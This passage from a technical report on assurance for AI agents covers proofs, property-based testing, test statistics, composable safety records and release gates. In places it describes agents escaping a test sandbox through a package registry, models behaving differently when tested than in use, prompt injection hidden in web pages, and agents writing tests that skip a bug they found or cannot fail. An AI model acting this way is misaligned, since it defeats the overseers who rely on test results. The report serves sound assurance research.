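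The proof also assumes that the underlying theory is consistent, meaning that it cannot prove both a statement and its opposite. If a consistent theory proves that no violation ever occurs, then none does. Otherwise, some input would cause a violation after a finite number of steps, and the theory could prove this by calculating those steps. It would then prove that the program is both safe and unsafe. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Consistency is probably the least worrying of the four assumptions, because a great many proofs share the same theory and logicians have studied such theories for a century.

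Definitions are more likely to cause trouble. The edit tool's proof depends on how the author defines "inside the project folder". If the definition is "the path begins with /project", then /project/../secrets counts as inside, although the two dots lead back out of the folder. The theorem is still true and the kernel accepts it, but the tool can overwrite the secrets file. No checker can detect this from the proof alone, because the proof doesn't record what the author meant.

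Finally, the model has to match the deployed system. In the edit tool's model, nothing happens between `check` and `write`. On a real computer, another program could replace the approved file with a symbolic link to a file elsewhere between those two steps. In Kang and Kim's reconstruction of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. A safety proof that modeled the registry as the tests did would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

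Engineers can narrow this gap by proving theorems about compiled programs, as Anthropic and Theorem did, because the proof no longer depends on the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) extends the approach to x86, the processor family in most laptops and servers, and presents what may be the first published machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process running a compiled x86 program. A release gate can confirm that the deployed file is identical to the one in the theorem. Only observation and testing can show whether the processor and the operating system behave like their models.

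### Why a neural network seldom has a specification

A neural network is a program too, so in principle a theorem could describe its behaviour, but the theorem is hard to state. To prove that a camera network always detects pedestrians, an engineer would need a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Anyone who had that formula could use it directly instead of training a network. Kang and Kim make a more general point about learning from data. A kernel can check whether a proof is correct, but the answer to an empirical question depends on the world, so it can't be calculated from definitions.

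The claims in the cyber inability argument are harder still. "The model does not help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure" would require a formula that defines which texts help which people. A developer could substitute a condition that a program can check, such as "the output contains no code from this list of known exploits", but a model could satisfy it and still explain an attack in plain English.

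Specifications are easier to write when a network's inputs and outputs have a physical meaning. If a network steers a vehicle using measured distances and speeds, engineers can require it never to turn towards an obstacle less than two metres away. A proof that it meets this requirement would still assume that the sensors measure distance correctly.

For an AI agent, the ordinary code around the model is usually a more practical target for proof than the model itself. The edit tool's proof makes no assumptions about who calls the operations, with which paths or in what order, so it covers every request a language model could make through the tool, including mistaken or malicious ones. Nobody has to specify the model's behaviour. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", such as one by Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024, also aim to base safety on proofs of this kind.

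Some developers have started applying formal methods to this surrounding code. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but point out that such a run does not yet establish that the code is correct. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying experts are still needed, but the Tokeneer case supports their view that the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model.

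For the file-editing agent, C2 could become a theorem about the tool's compiled code, and E1 could stay as a check that the model of the file system is realistic. C1 would still need the premise that the agent reaches the disk only through its tools, and the earlier build-server script violates that premise.

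## Property-based testing: claims written as code and tried on generated inputs

Proving C2 requires modeling the file system and finding an invariant. A property-based test tries the claim on many generated inputs without either step. It establishes less than a proof, but it works on almost any program a developer can run. E1, the report of 10,000 refused paths, came from such a test.

### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

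An ordinary test checks that one chosen input gives the expected output, for example that sorting [1, 3, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. The programmer has to think of every case, and anyone who overlooked a case while writing the program will probably overlook it again while writing the tests.

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, presented a tool for the programming language Haskell that checks general laws instead. One of their laws is about reversing two lists joined end to end:

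```
reverse (xs ++ ys)  ==  reverse ys ++ reverse xs
```

QuickCheck generates 100 random pairs of lists and compares the two sides. If the programmer forgets to swap the lists on the right, it soon prints a counterexample, such as xs = [2] and ys = [-2, 1].

How well a law is tested depends on the generator that produces its inputs. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but 43 of them used an empty list, because long random lists are rarely sorted. In a larger case study of an algorithm that matches symbolic expressions, more than 95% of the usable cases were trivial. They warned of a "false sense of security" and wrote a custom generator, which reduced the trivial share to 20–25%.

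Random counterexamples can also be too large to understand. Andy Gill, an early user, extended QuickCheck to look for a smaller input that still failed. This step is now called shrinking, and Hypothesis, the main property-based testing library for Python, does it automatically. Hypothesis calls a generator a "strategy", and a line beginning with `@given` attaches it to a test function. By default, Hypothesis tries 100 inputs.

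### One claim as a Python test

Suppose the file-editing agent gets a new tool for deleting files, and the developer wants to test the claim "the agent never deletes a file outside its working directory". The directory is called `project`. The tool tidies up the requested path, checks that it begins with the path of `project`, and deletes the file:

```python
def delete(project, path):
    target = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(project, path))
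    if target.startswith(project) and os.path.isfile(target):
        os.remove(target)

names = st.sampled_from(["a.txt", "..", "project", "project-old"])

@settings(max_examples=2000)
@given(st.lists(names, min_size=1, max_size=6))
def test_never_deletes_outside(parts):
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as top:
        project = make_files(top)
        before = files_outside(top, project)
        delete(project, "/".join(parts))
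        assert files_outside(top, project) == before
```

The strategy builds paths from one to six parts, where ".." means "go up one folder". For each path, the test creates a fresh temporary folder, and `make_files` puts three files in it: `project/a.txt`, `project-old/a.txt` and an `a.txt` beside the two folders. `files_outside` lists every file not in `project`. The last line of the test is the oracle.

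Suppose Hypothesis generates the path `project-old/../../project-old/a.txt`:

1. The tool starts from `project` and cancels each ".." against the folder before it, which leaves `project-old/a.txt` in the temporary folder.
2. The full path of that file begins with the full path of `project`, because the name "project-old" begins with "project". The check passes and the tool deletes the file.
3. The list of outside files is now one file shorter, so the assertion fails.

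Hypothesis then shrinks the path. Dropping the first part gives a path that leads out of the temporary folder, where the tool deletes nothing. Dropping the first two parts gives `../project-old/a.txt`, which still fails. The test passes if any of the remaining three parts is missing, so Hypothesis reports the three-part path, and the developer can easily see the mistake. Comparing the target with `project/`, including the slash, fixes it.

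Only 13 of the 5,460 possible lists trigger the bug. If each length were equally likely, about one try in 220 would find it, so a run of the default 100 tries would miss it 63% of the time. With 2,000 tries, the chance of a miss falls to about 1 in 10,000.

The test would also have missed the bug if the oracle's helper, `files_outside`, had used the same `startswith` comparison, because the helper would have counted `project-old` as part of `project`. The test also cannot catch a deletion through a symbolic link, because no generated folder contains one.

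### An agent that proposes its own properties

Finding good properties takes time and knowledge of the code. Hypothesis has long included a "ghostwriter" that drafts tests by fixed rules. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) instead used an AI agent built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The agent read a Python module, proposed properties, and wrote and ran the tests. When a test failed, the agent used a checklist to decide whether the code or the test was wrong, and it wrote a bug report only if it concluded that the code was wrong.

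The team ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 packages. They chose 30 of the packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent produced 984 bug reports at a total cost of about $5,500. Claude then scored the reports, and two of the authors reviewed some of them:

| Reports reviewed | Valid bugs | Valid and worth reporting |
|---|---|---|
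| 50 drawn at random from the top 80% by score | 56% | 32% |
| All 21 with the highest score | 86% | 81% |

The random sample had only 50 reports, so the true share of valid bugs could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The share among all 984 reports is probably lower than in the sample, because the sample left out the fifth with the worst scores. The reviewers also found the question hard. Their agreement before discussion was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

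Some of the bugs were serious. A function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that has only positive values. A function in an Amazon library that was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk over and over. The agent found this by testing whether joining the chunks restored the original dictionary. The team reported five bugs, and maintainers merged three of the fixes.

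The false alarms often came from misreading what the programmer intended. In the web library Requests, the LookupDict class is built on Python's dictionary type, so the agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary. A maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it was not meant to. For a date library, the agent proposed that Easter always falls on a Sunday in March or April. But the library can return Easter as a date in the old Julian calendar, and Python gives the wrong weekday for that date because it uses the modern calendar. Orthodox Easter can also fall in May. The maintainers replied that the library's behaviour was intended.

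Another fault in the published test for the Easter report is that its assertions sit inside a block that catches and ignores every exception, including failed assertions, so the test as printed can never fail. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, the team's later account, describes a run in which the agent noticed this mistake in its own work. After a property passed, the agent saw that it had wrapped the whole test in such a block, and removing the block exposed a real bug.

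In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), Naziri, Qin and colleagues ran the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. Two of the researchers classified 30 raw test failures and found that only 9 were real faults. In a separate bug hunt, an AI agent discarded false positives, and the researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. They reported 180 bugs, of which maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, with the rest undecided. The filtering probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

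Only 24 of those 180 bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The others were wrong results, which a test can detect only if someone has written down what the right result looks like. In one case, a job scheduler listed a task for a Monday, although according to the manual the setting meant Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday.

For a safety case, the bugs that such agents miss matter more than their false alarms. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in Python libraries and asked AI models to find them with property-based tests. The best model found 83%. In a sample of the misses, 31% occurred because the tests discarded the inputs that trigger the bug, and another 31% because the generators could not produce those inputs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% when told to cover the whole specification, but only 39% when asked for a failing test, because it usually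 stopped after one bug.

An agent can find a bug and then write a test that avoids it. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which the agent reported that a PyTorch function failed on a certain kind of call, but its final test no longer generated such calls. If a developer kept the test but lost the report, the test would pass despite the bug the agent had found. Naziri and colleagues recommend recording the inputs that a test leaves out.

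Part of the problem is that Maaz and colleagues wrote the agent's prompt for finding bugs. It instructs the agent to test only properties that the code explicitly claims to have, and to leave out some valid inputs rather than include invalid ones. This is sensible when each false report wastes a maintainer's time. In a safety case, a missed input is worse than a false alarm because it can leave a false claim undetected.

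The instructions also limit which claims the agent can propose. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the properties came from documentation. If a delete tool's documentation never mentions other folders, an agent that follows the prompt has no reason to test them. Such an agent can find where code violates the claims made about it, but people still have to work out from the hazards which claims the code should satisfy.

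### When the program under test is a language model

The Python test calls the delete tool directly, while the claim is about the agent. To test the agent, the generator would have to produce tasks, such as "tidy up the old drafts", and project folders to go with them. A language model would then choose the deletions. The oracle could stay the same, because a list of files shows what happened whoever made the decision. (VERA's verifiers judge agent runs by their effects in a similar way.)

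The trouble is that the same task can end differently each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and ran every task five times. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the choice of words wherever the model allowed it. Results still varied, partly because the number of requests a server handles at once can change tiny rounding errors in the calculation. They measured consistency for each task with the formula

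```
consistency = (2p - 1)^2      where p is the share of runs that succeed
```

This gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, including recent ones. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning.

Variation also interferes with shrinking. Suppose a long task and a shorter version of it each lead to a forbidden deletion in one run out of ten. If the shrinker runs the shorter version only once, there is a 90% chance that no deletion occurs and the shrinker wrongly treats the removed words as necessary. It would have to run each candidate 29 times to have a 95% chance of triggering the deletion at least once.

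Developers can make tests repeatable by replacing the model with prepared responses, a technique called mocking. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines mocking with recordings of what the agent did and automatic checks on those recordings. A developer could use a mock that always returns a request to delete `../project-old/a.txt` and confirm that the tool rejects it. This tests the code around the model but does not show how often the real model would make the request.

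Many claims about language models have no clear oracle either, since no simple program can decide whether a summary is fair or medical advice is safe. Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, partly avoids this problem. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the tester asks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that it equals the sine of π − 0.7.

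Such rules are called metamorphic relations. In an example from *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a model classifies a text as positive or negative. Nobody has to label the texts, so one relation can be used for millions of tests. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests on three language models with 36 relations. The tool in *LLMORPH* (2026) automates such tests.

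But a relation checks only that outputs are consistent with each other. A classifier that calls every text positive satisfies the synonym rule. If a relation required the file-editing agent to respond the same way to English and French requests to delete an outside file, an agent that deleted the file both times would pass.

A relation can also break when the system has no fault. A synonym may change the meaning of a sentence, or two outputs may differ only because the system's output varies between runs. To measure that variation, a tester has to run the original input several times.

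### How much a clean record can establish

Since a model may behave differently on each run, the useful question is how often it breaks the rule. Suppose the developer runs the agent on 3,000 independently generated tasks and sees no forbidden deletion. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^3000. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

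```
(1 - p)^3000 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.000998, or about 0.1%
```

For large numbers of runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, the system would pass every run at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. That probability would also depend on what the developer believed about the rate before testing.

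A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 violations in a million runs, and a popular coding agent could reach a million runs quickly. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a violation. Rabanser and colleagues cite a civil aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

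The calculation has to include every run. One violation in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%. If the developer then changes the agent, the new version needs 3,000 runs of its own. Restarting the test until it passes is worse, because an agent with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation, but a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts.

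Release gates usually rely on far fewer runs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends pass^k, which counts a test case as passed only if all k runs succeed. Song suggests three to five runs per case and, for safety rules, requires every case to pass. The better-known pass@k requires only one success in k runs. An agent that obeys a rule 90% of the time has a 99.999% chance of satisfying pass@5 on a case but only a 59% chance of satisfying pass^5, so only pass^k makes sense for a safety rule.

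Suppose a gate demands five passes on each of 100 cases. An agent that breaks the rule in 1 run out of 1,000, on any case, has a 0.999^500 chance of passing, or about 61%. The table compares this gate with the test of 3,000 runs:

| True violation rate | Chance of passing 500 runs | Chance of passing 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 74% |

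The gate is good at stopping an agent that breaks the rule once in a hundred runs, but it will probably let through one that breaks it once in a thousand.

The 500 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only 100 situations, each run five times. Some failures depend on the situation rather than on chance. For instance, an agent might always delete the wrong file when two folders have similar names. Repeating other situations cannot reveal this failure. If 100 randomly drawn situations reveal no failures of this kind, that shows only that such failures affect less than about 3% of situations.

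Some gates are much looser. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate that requires a marketing assistant to pass 95% of safety tests, and calls this "near-zero tolerance". If such a gate used 100 tests, an assistant with a 3% chance of failing each test would have a 92% chance of passing the gate.

Under the all-trials rule, an oracle that wrongly reports a violation in 1 run out of 1,000 will make the gate block a safe agent 39% of the time. Developers may then dismiss failures as noise or rerun the gate until it passes.

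### Real users and attackers

All these bounds apply only to the mix of inputs the generator produces. Claessen and Hughes observed that random testing works best when test data resemble the data a program will receive in use, and that for reusable code nobody knows what those data will be. If an agent receives a different mix of inputs in use, the bound can be badly wrong.

Suppose the agent makes a forbidden deletion in 5% of tasks where the project contains a symbolic link, and never otherwise. If the generator adds a link to 1 project in 1,000, the violation rate in testing is 0.005%, and the agent has an 86% chance of passing all 3,000 runs. If 1 real project in 10 contains a link, the violation rate in use is 0.5%. This is five times the supposed upper bound of 0.1%, even though the arithmetic was right and every run was independent.

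Developers can reduce the mismatch by drawing test tasks from records of real use, but these records become outdated as users and their projects change. A model that can distinguish tests from real use creates a different mismatch, because it may behave well on a task in testing and badly on the same task in use.

The bound no longer applies when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one instruction in a billion always makes the agent delete an outside file. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users might never type it. But an attacker who finds it can hide it in a web page or document, and the agent will delete the file whenever it reads that text.

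Even without a special instruction, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Rabanser and colleagues' reliability measures for this kind of study cover only natural variation and accidental faults, not attacks.

A proof about the delete tool would also cover the attacker's inputs, within the proof's model of the file system. For the language model itself, developers have to search for harmful inputs as an attacker would. A search that finds nothing shows that those testers failed with those methods and that amount of effort, but it doesn't put an upper bound on how often a better attacker would succeed.

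## The Composable Assurance Framework: a safety case that blocks deployment

A property-based test produces a result for one component on one mix of inputs. A deployed AI system includes documents, models and tools that may each have their own results, so a release gate needs a way to combine those results. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026), a paper from the AI conference AAAI, proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which stores each result as a small record attached to a particular file. Rules derive new records when files change or merge, and a program allows or blocks a release according to the outcome. The only evidence for the framework is one illustrative case study of a chatbot, which Zhao describes as a proof of concept.

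### Six fields and a hash

Zhao calls each record a Formal Safety Assertion. It has six fields, shown here with Zhao's example of an image classifier:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A name that programs can look up | Robustness.Adv.L2 |
| Description | The same claim in words | Robustness against small hostile changes to an image |
| Metric | How someone measured it | Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at strength 0.5 |
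| Value | The result | 0.85 |
| Evidence | A hash of the file, and where to find the test log | Hash of the model, address of the log |
| Context | The conditions of the test | ResNet50 model, CIFAR-10 images, PyTorch 2.0 |

The value means little without its metric and context, because the same classifier could score far lower against stronger attacks or on other images.

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash. Zhao suggests SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a developer retrains the classifier, the new file's hash won't match the recorded one, and the gate can block its release until someone repeats the test.

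Other developers could not read these records without adopting Zhao's format. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues instead extend OSCAL, an existing US standard for cybersecurity compliance records. Their software writes the evidence while a model trains, and they tried it on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system.

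### Propagation, aggregation and dependency

A propagation rule applies when a process turns one file into another, as when a dataset becomes a trained model. Sometimes the rule has to replace a property of the first file with a different property for the second. Suppose a dataset is recorded as containing no personal information. Training adds the risk that the model memorises its data, so the rule replaces this yes-or-no record with a score between 0 and 1 for resistance to memorisation. A tester can't calculate the score from the old record and has to measure it, for example with attacks that try to tell whether a given text was in the training data.

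An aggregation rule combines the records of several components. Zhao's example is an ensemble of two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The suggested rule gives the ensemble the lower score, 0.6, which Zhao calls conservative.

A dependency rule makes one property of a system conditional on others. A chatbot might count as "truthful" only if its data are accurate and its search step finds the right documents. Release policies can then require "truthful" without listing the details, and a developer can tighten the definition in one place. But a careless edit to the definition weakens every policy that uses it.

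After a change, the framework reworks only the records that depend on the changed file, much as the Evidential Tool Bus does. Zhao estimates from the number of records and links that even a full check would take seconds.

### The chatbot example

The chatbot searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The collection starts with 8,000 documents and an accuracy of 0.95. The developer then adds 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80. A rule weights each score by the number of documents:

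```
(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000  =  9,200 / 10,000  =  0.92
```

(Zhao calls this propagation, although a merger of two datasets fits the paper's own definition of aggregation.)

Next, the developer trains the search model. A program reads the training log and confirms that the error on held-out data stayed below 0.05 for the last ten passes through the training data. Later scores for the search model count only if this confirmation is on record, so a good test result cannot make up for a failed training run.

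After deployment, a monitoring service checks the facts in a sample of 1,000 answers. At first 2% of the answers contain errors, but several weeks later 5% do. This exceeds the policy's limit of 3%, so the system alerts the engineers on call. Because the rate also exceeds a second limit of 4%, the system automatically restores the previous version of the chatbot.

No version of the chatbot in Zhao's case study fails a check before release, although Zhao writes in the abstract that the study shows the framework blocking deployments that break the policy. The example sets no minimum for the 0.92 and includes no deliberately faulty version to show that the gate can block a release. The only enforcement it describes happens after deployment. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) had already proposed continuous checks that shut a system down or alert people when it breaks a requirement.

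The rollback might not help either. Zhao suggests that the error rate rose because users had started asking about topics the documents cover poorly. The previous version would face the same questions, and if it has fewer documents, it could do worse. Before switching, a program could run both versions on a sample of recent questions and keep the better one, or take the chatbot offline if both exceed the error limit.

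The limits also don't account for chance. With 50 errors in 1,000 answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.5%, which is clearly above the alert limit but not clearly above the rollback limit. A chatbot whose true rate stayed at 2% would still reach 30 errors in about one sample out of 50, so if the service took a new sample every day, the engineers would get a false alarm about every seven weeks.

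### Documents and questions

The figure of 0.92 is correct for a document picked at random from the collection, but users do not pick documents at random. New documents often cover new products or recent events, which people may ask about more. If 60% of questions draw on the new documents, the accuracy that users meet is

```
0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80  =  0.86
```

Suppose the release policy required a score of at least 0.90. The merged collection would pass at 0.92, but the score on users' actual questions would fall below 0.90 once more than a third of them drew on the new documents. No file would have changed, so nothing would trigger the framework to recalculate the score. A developer could instead weight the two sources by how often the search step uses them, and update the weights from recent logs.

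Even 0.86 depends on the assumption that questions are spread evenly within each source. If most users ask about one page and that page is wrong, most of them will get a wrong answer, however accurate the rest of the collection is.

### When the lower score is the best case

Two models have no majority when they disagree, so the ensemble's score depends on how the system handles disagreement. Suppose the system answers only if both models agree, and succeeds only if both are right. On 100 test cases, the first model fails 20 and the second fails 40. If the second model's failures include all 20 of the first's, both models are right on 60 cases. If the models fail on different cases, there are 60 failures in total, and both are right on only 40. The guaranteed score is therefore 0.4, and Zhao's "conservative" 0.6 is the highest possible.

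This is the same calculation as adding up doubts in Assurance 2.0. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, state the general rule for m components that must all succeed:

```
max(0, p1 + ... + pm - (m - 1))  ≤  P(all succeed)  ≤  min(p1, ..., pm)
```

Neither limit can be improved without more information, and for four components that each succeed 75% of the time, the lower one is zero.

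The lower score would be a safe figure if one right answer were enough, because the ensemble would then succeed at least 80% of the time. But a majority vote among three models can score below it. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues worked through every way in which three classifiers could each get six of ten cases right. The majority was right on four to nine cases. The worst result occurs when all three are right on the same four cases and only one is right on each of the others.

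The overlap between failures therefore has to be measured. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. For a chain in which both agents must succeed, this much overlap brings the true figure close to the lower of the two scores, so Zhao's rule would be nearly right. But it makes a backup much less useful. Suppose two copies of a model check outputs for harmful content, and each misses 10% of it. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1%. With a 90% overlap, both would miss the same 9.5% or so, and the second copy would add almost nothing.

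Using a different model as the second agent significantly reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not significantly reduce it further. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 5%, so no vote among them could be right on more than 95% of the problems. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%.

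Voting can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer.

The simplest remedy is to test the combined system and record the result. If this is too expensive, developers can still narrow the range by recording which test cases each component passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for a chain of four agents. Using the success rates of each agent and each pair, they could guarantee that the whole chain would succeed at least about 25% of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this minimum to 41%. Zhao's records hold only a total score, though the logs they point to could contain the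 individual results.

Zhao suggests letting the value field hold a range and letting developers choose between rules such as the worst case, a weighted average or referral to a person. Other researchers have proposed similar extensions. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* splits each confidence figure into belief, disbelief and uncertainty to distinguish missing evidence from bad evidence. In *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence, whoever writes the case also writes the combining rule for each argument step. A program can then apply the rule every time, but the person choosing it has to know how the components fail.

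### The direction of the "truthful" rule

Zhao writes the dependency rule for the chatbot as a logical formula. In words:

```
"truthful" is valid  implies  data accuracy is verified AND retrieval is verified
```

This formula lets a gate reject a chatbot, because "truthful" is not valid if nobody has verified the data. Approving a chatbot requires the converse, that the chatbot is truthful if the data and retrieval are verified. Zhao's code appears to rely on the converse, because it checks the supporting records and then accepts "truthful" as valid.

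But the converse is doubtful, because the chatbot could find an accurate document that says a shop closes at five and still tell the user that it closes at six. The rule needs at least one more condition, that answers agree with the documents they are based on. Under Assurance 2.0, the author would have to state and defend a side-claim that the listed conditions are enough. A theorem prover could not derive "truthful" from the published formula, but it could once someone had reversed the arrow.

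The property names do not match either. Zhao's sample policy looks for a property called "Data.Accuracy" with the value "Certified-v3", while the chatbot example records "Factual.Accuracy" as a number. A gate that ran this policy on these records would find no data record, so it should block the release however good the data are.

### Tying a result to the deployed system

In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the chatbot-ranking site LMArena acknowledged that the version of Meta's Llama 4 it had ranked was customised to appeal to human voters, and promised to add the publicly available version. If the ranking had included a hash of the tested model, anyone who downloaded the public version could have seen that the files were different. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a model that is only available online, because they have no file to hash.

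A hash also covers only the file it was computed from, which in Zhao's classifier example is the model. The file-editing agent would also need hashes of its prompt, tool list and settings. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduces an industry format that handles part of this. NVIDIA, which signs its models this way, explains that one signature covers a list of hashes for the weights, configuration and other files, so users can verify them together. The signature identifies the model but does not cover its test results. Google (2025) listed signed evaluation results as future work.

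Even a matching hash does not prove that anyone ran the test. In the classifier's record, the evidence field contains a hash of the model but only the address of the log. An engineer could edit the log, or enter 0.95 instead of 0.85, and the model's hash would still match. The record for the merged documents contains hashes of the two earlier records but no hash of the new collection, so someone could replace all 10,000 documents without causing a mismatch.

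Secure hardware can close some of these gaps. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's operator cannot read it, and signs a hash of the software it runs. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load the model, test code and test data into an enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of all three to the result. A second enclave can later prove to users that the model answering them is the one that was tested, which also guards against deploying the wrong version by mistake.

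Their prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small Llama model at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, though they expect newer hardware to bring the overhead down to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. On a general knowledge test, the compressed version scored 51.4% and the full version 58.9%.

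*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported the first such test of a company's proprietary model on another organisation's secret questions. The research institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a similar test with its own questions.

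The testers still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's statement, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm what was in it. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

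### Signed expert reviews

Some qualities, such as whether a system's values match those of its users, have no convincing metric. Zhao's answer is an Expert-Signed Attestation, a written review with the reviewer's digital signature. A policy can require both a score and a signature:

```
harmlessness score above 0.98  AND  ethical review approved
```

A high score cannot make up for a missing approval. Zhao proposes this as a future extension, and the chatbot example does not use it.

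A program can check that a review's signature is genuine, that the signer is on a list of approved reviewers and that nobody has changed the review since it was signed. People have to decide who belongs on the list, what the reviewers should examine and what would justify a refusal. They also have to resolve disagreements, because the gate requires a yes or no even if two reviewers approve a system and a third has serious doubts. The signature does not show how carefully anyone looked, so a reviewer who spent a month testing the system and one who signed after reading a summary would both satisfy the policy.

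Frequent updates make this harder. Zhao designed the framework for projects that may build hundreds of versions a day. If each signature applies to only one hash, every small change needs a new review, and busy experts may approve versions without reading them. If a signature carries over to later versions, it may cover a system that the expert would have rejected. The developer could list in advance which changes require a new review, but someone with the relevant expertise would have to write that list, because a one-line change to a prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour more than a large update to its documents.

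## Release gates tested with deliberately broken systems

The chatbot in Zhao's case study never failed a check before release, so the study could not show whether the gate would stop a bad version. A broken gate that passes everything gives the same results as a working one until someone submits a version that should fail.

Checks sometimes stop working without anyone noticing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) follows a healthcare platform that AI agents wrote for an operator with no software engineering training. One audit stopped running but produced no error. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks dropped out of the total. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator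 said. The remedy was to recreate specific failures on purpose and confirm that the tests then failed.

Software engineers call the general method mutation testing. They plant a small fault in a program, rerun the tests and check whether any fail. The share of planted faults that the tests catch measures the quality of the tests rather than that of the program.

### Acceptance tests written before the feature

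*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) makes testing with planted faults a condition of release. Soni's project, Antahkarana, is a runtime (the software that runs AI agents and carries out their actions) that can revise its own policies. Before adding a capability, Soni writes an acceptance test that a program can run and a measurement could fail, so the system can't set the standard for judging its own changes. One gate, for example, requires that injected instructions never cause a real action, and the runtime passed by blocking all 432 attacks in the test. The whole suite of gates runs again after each change.

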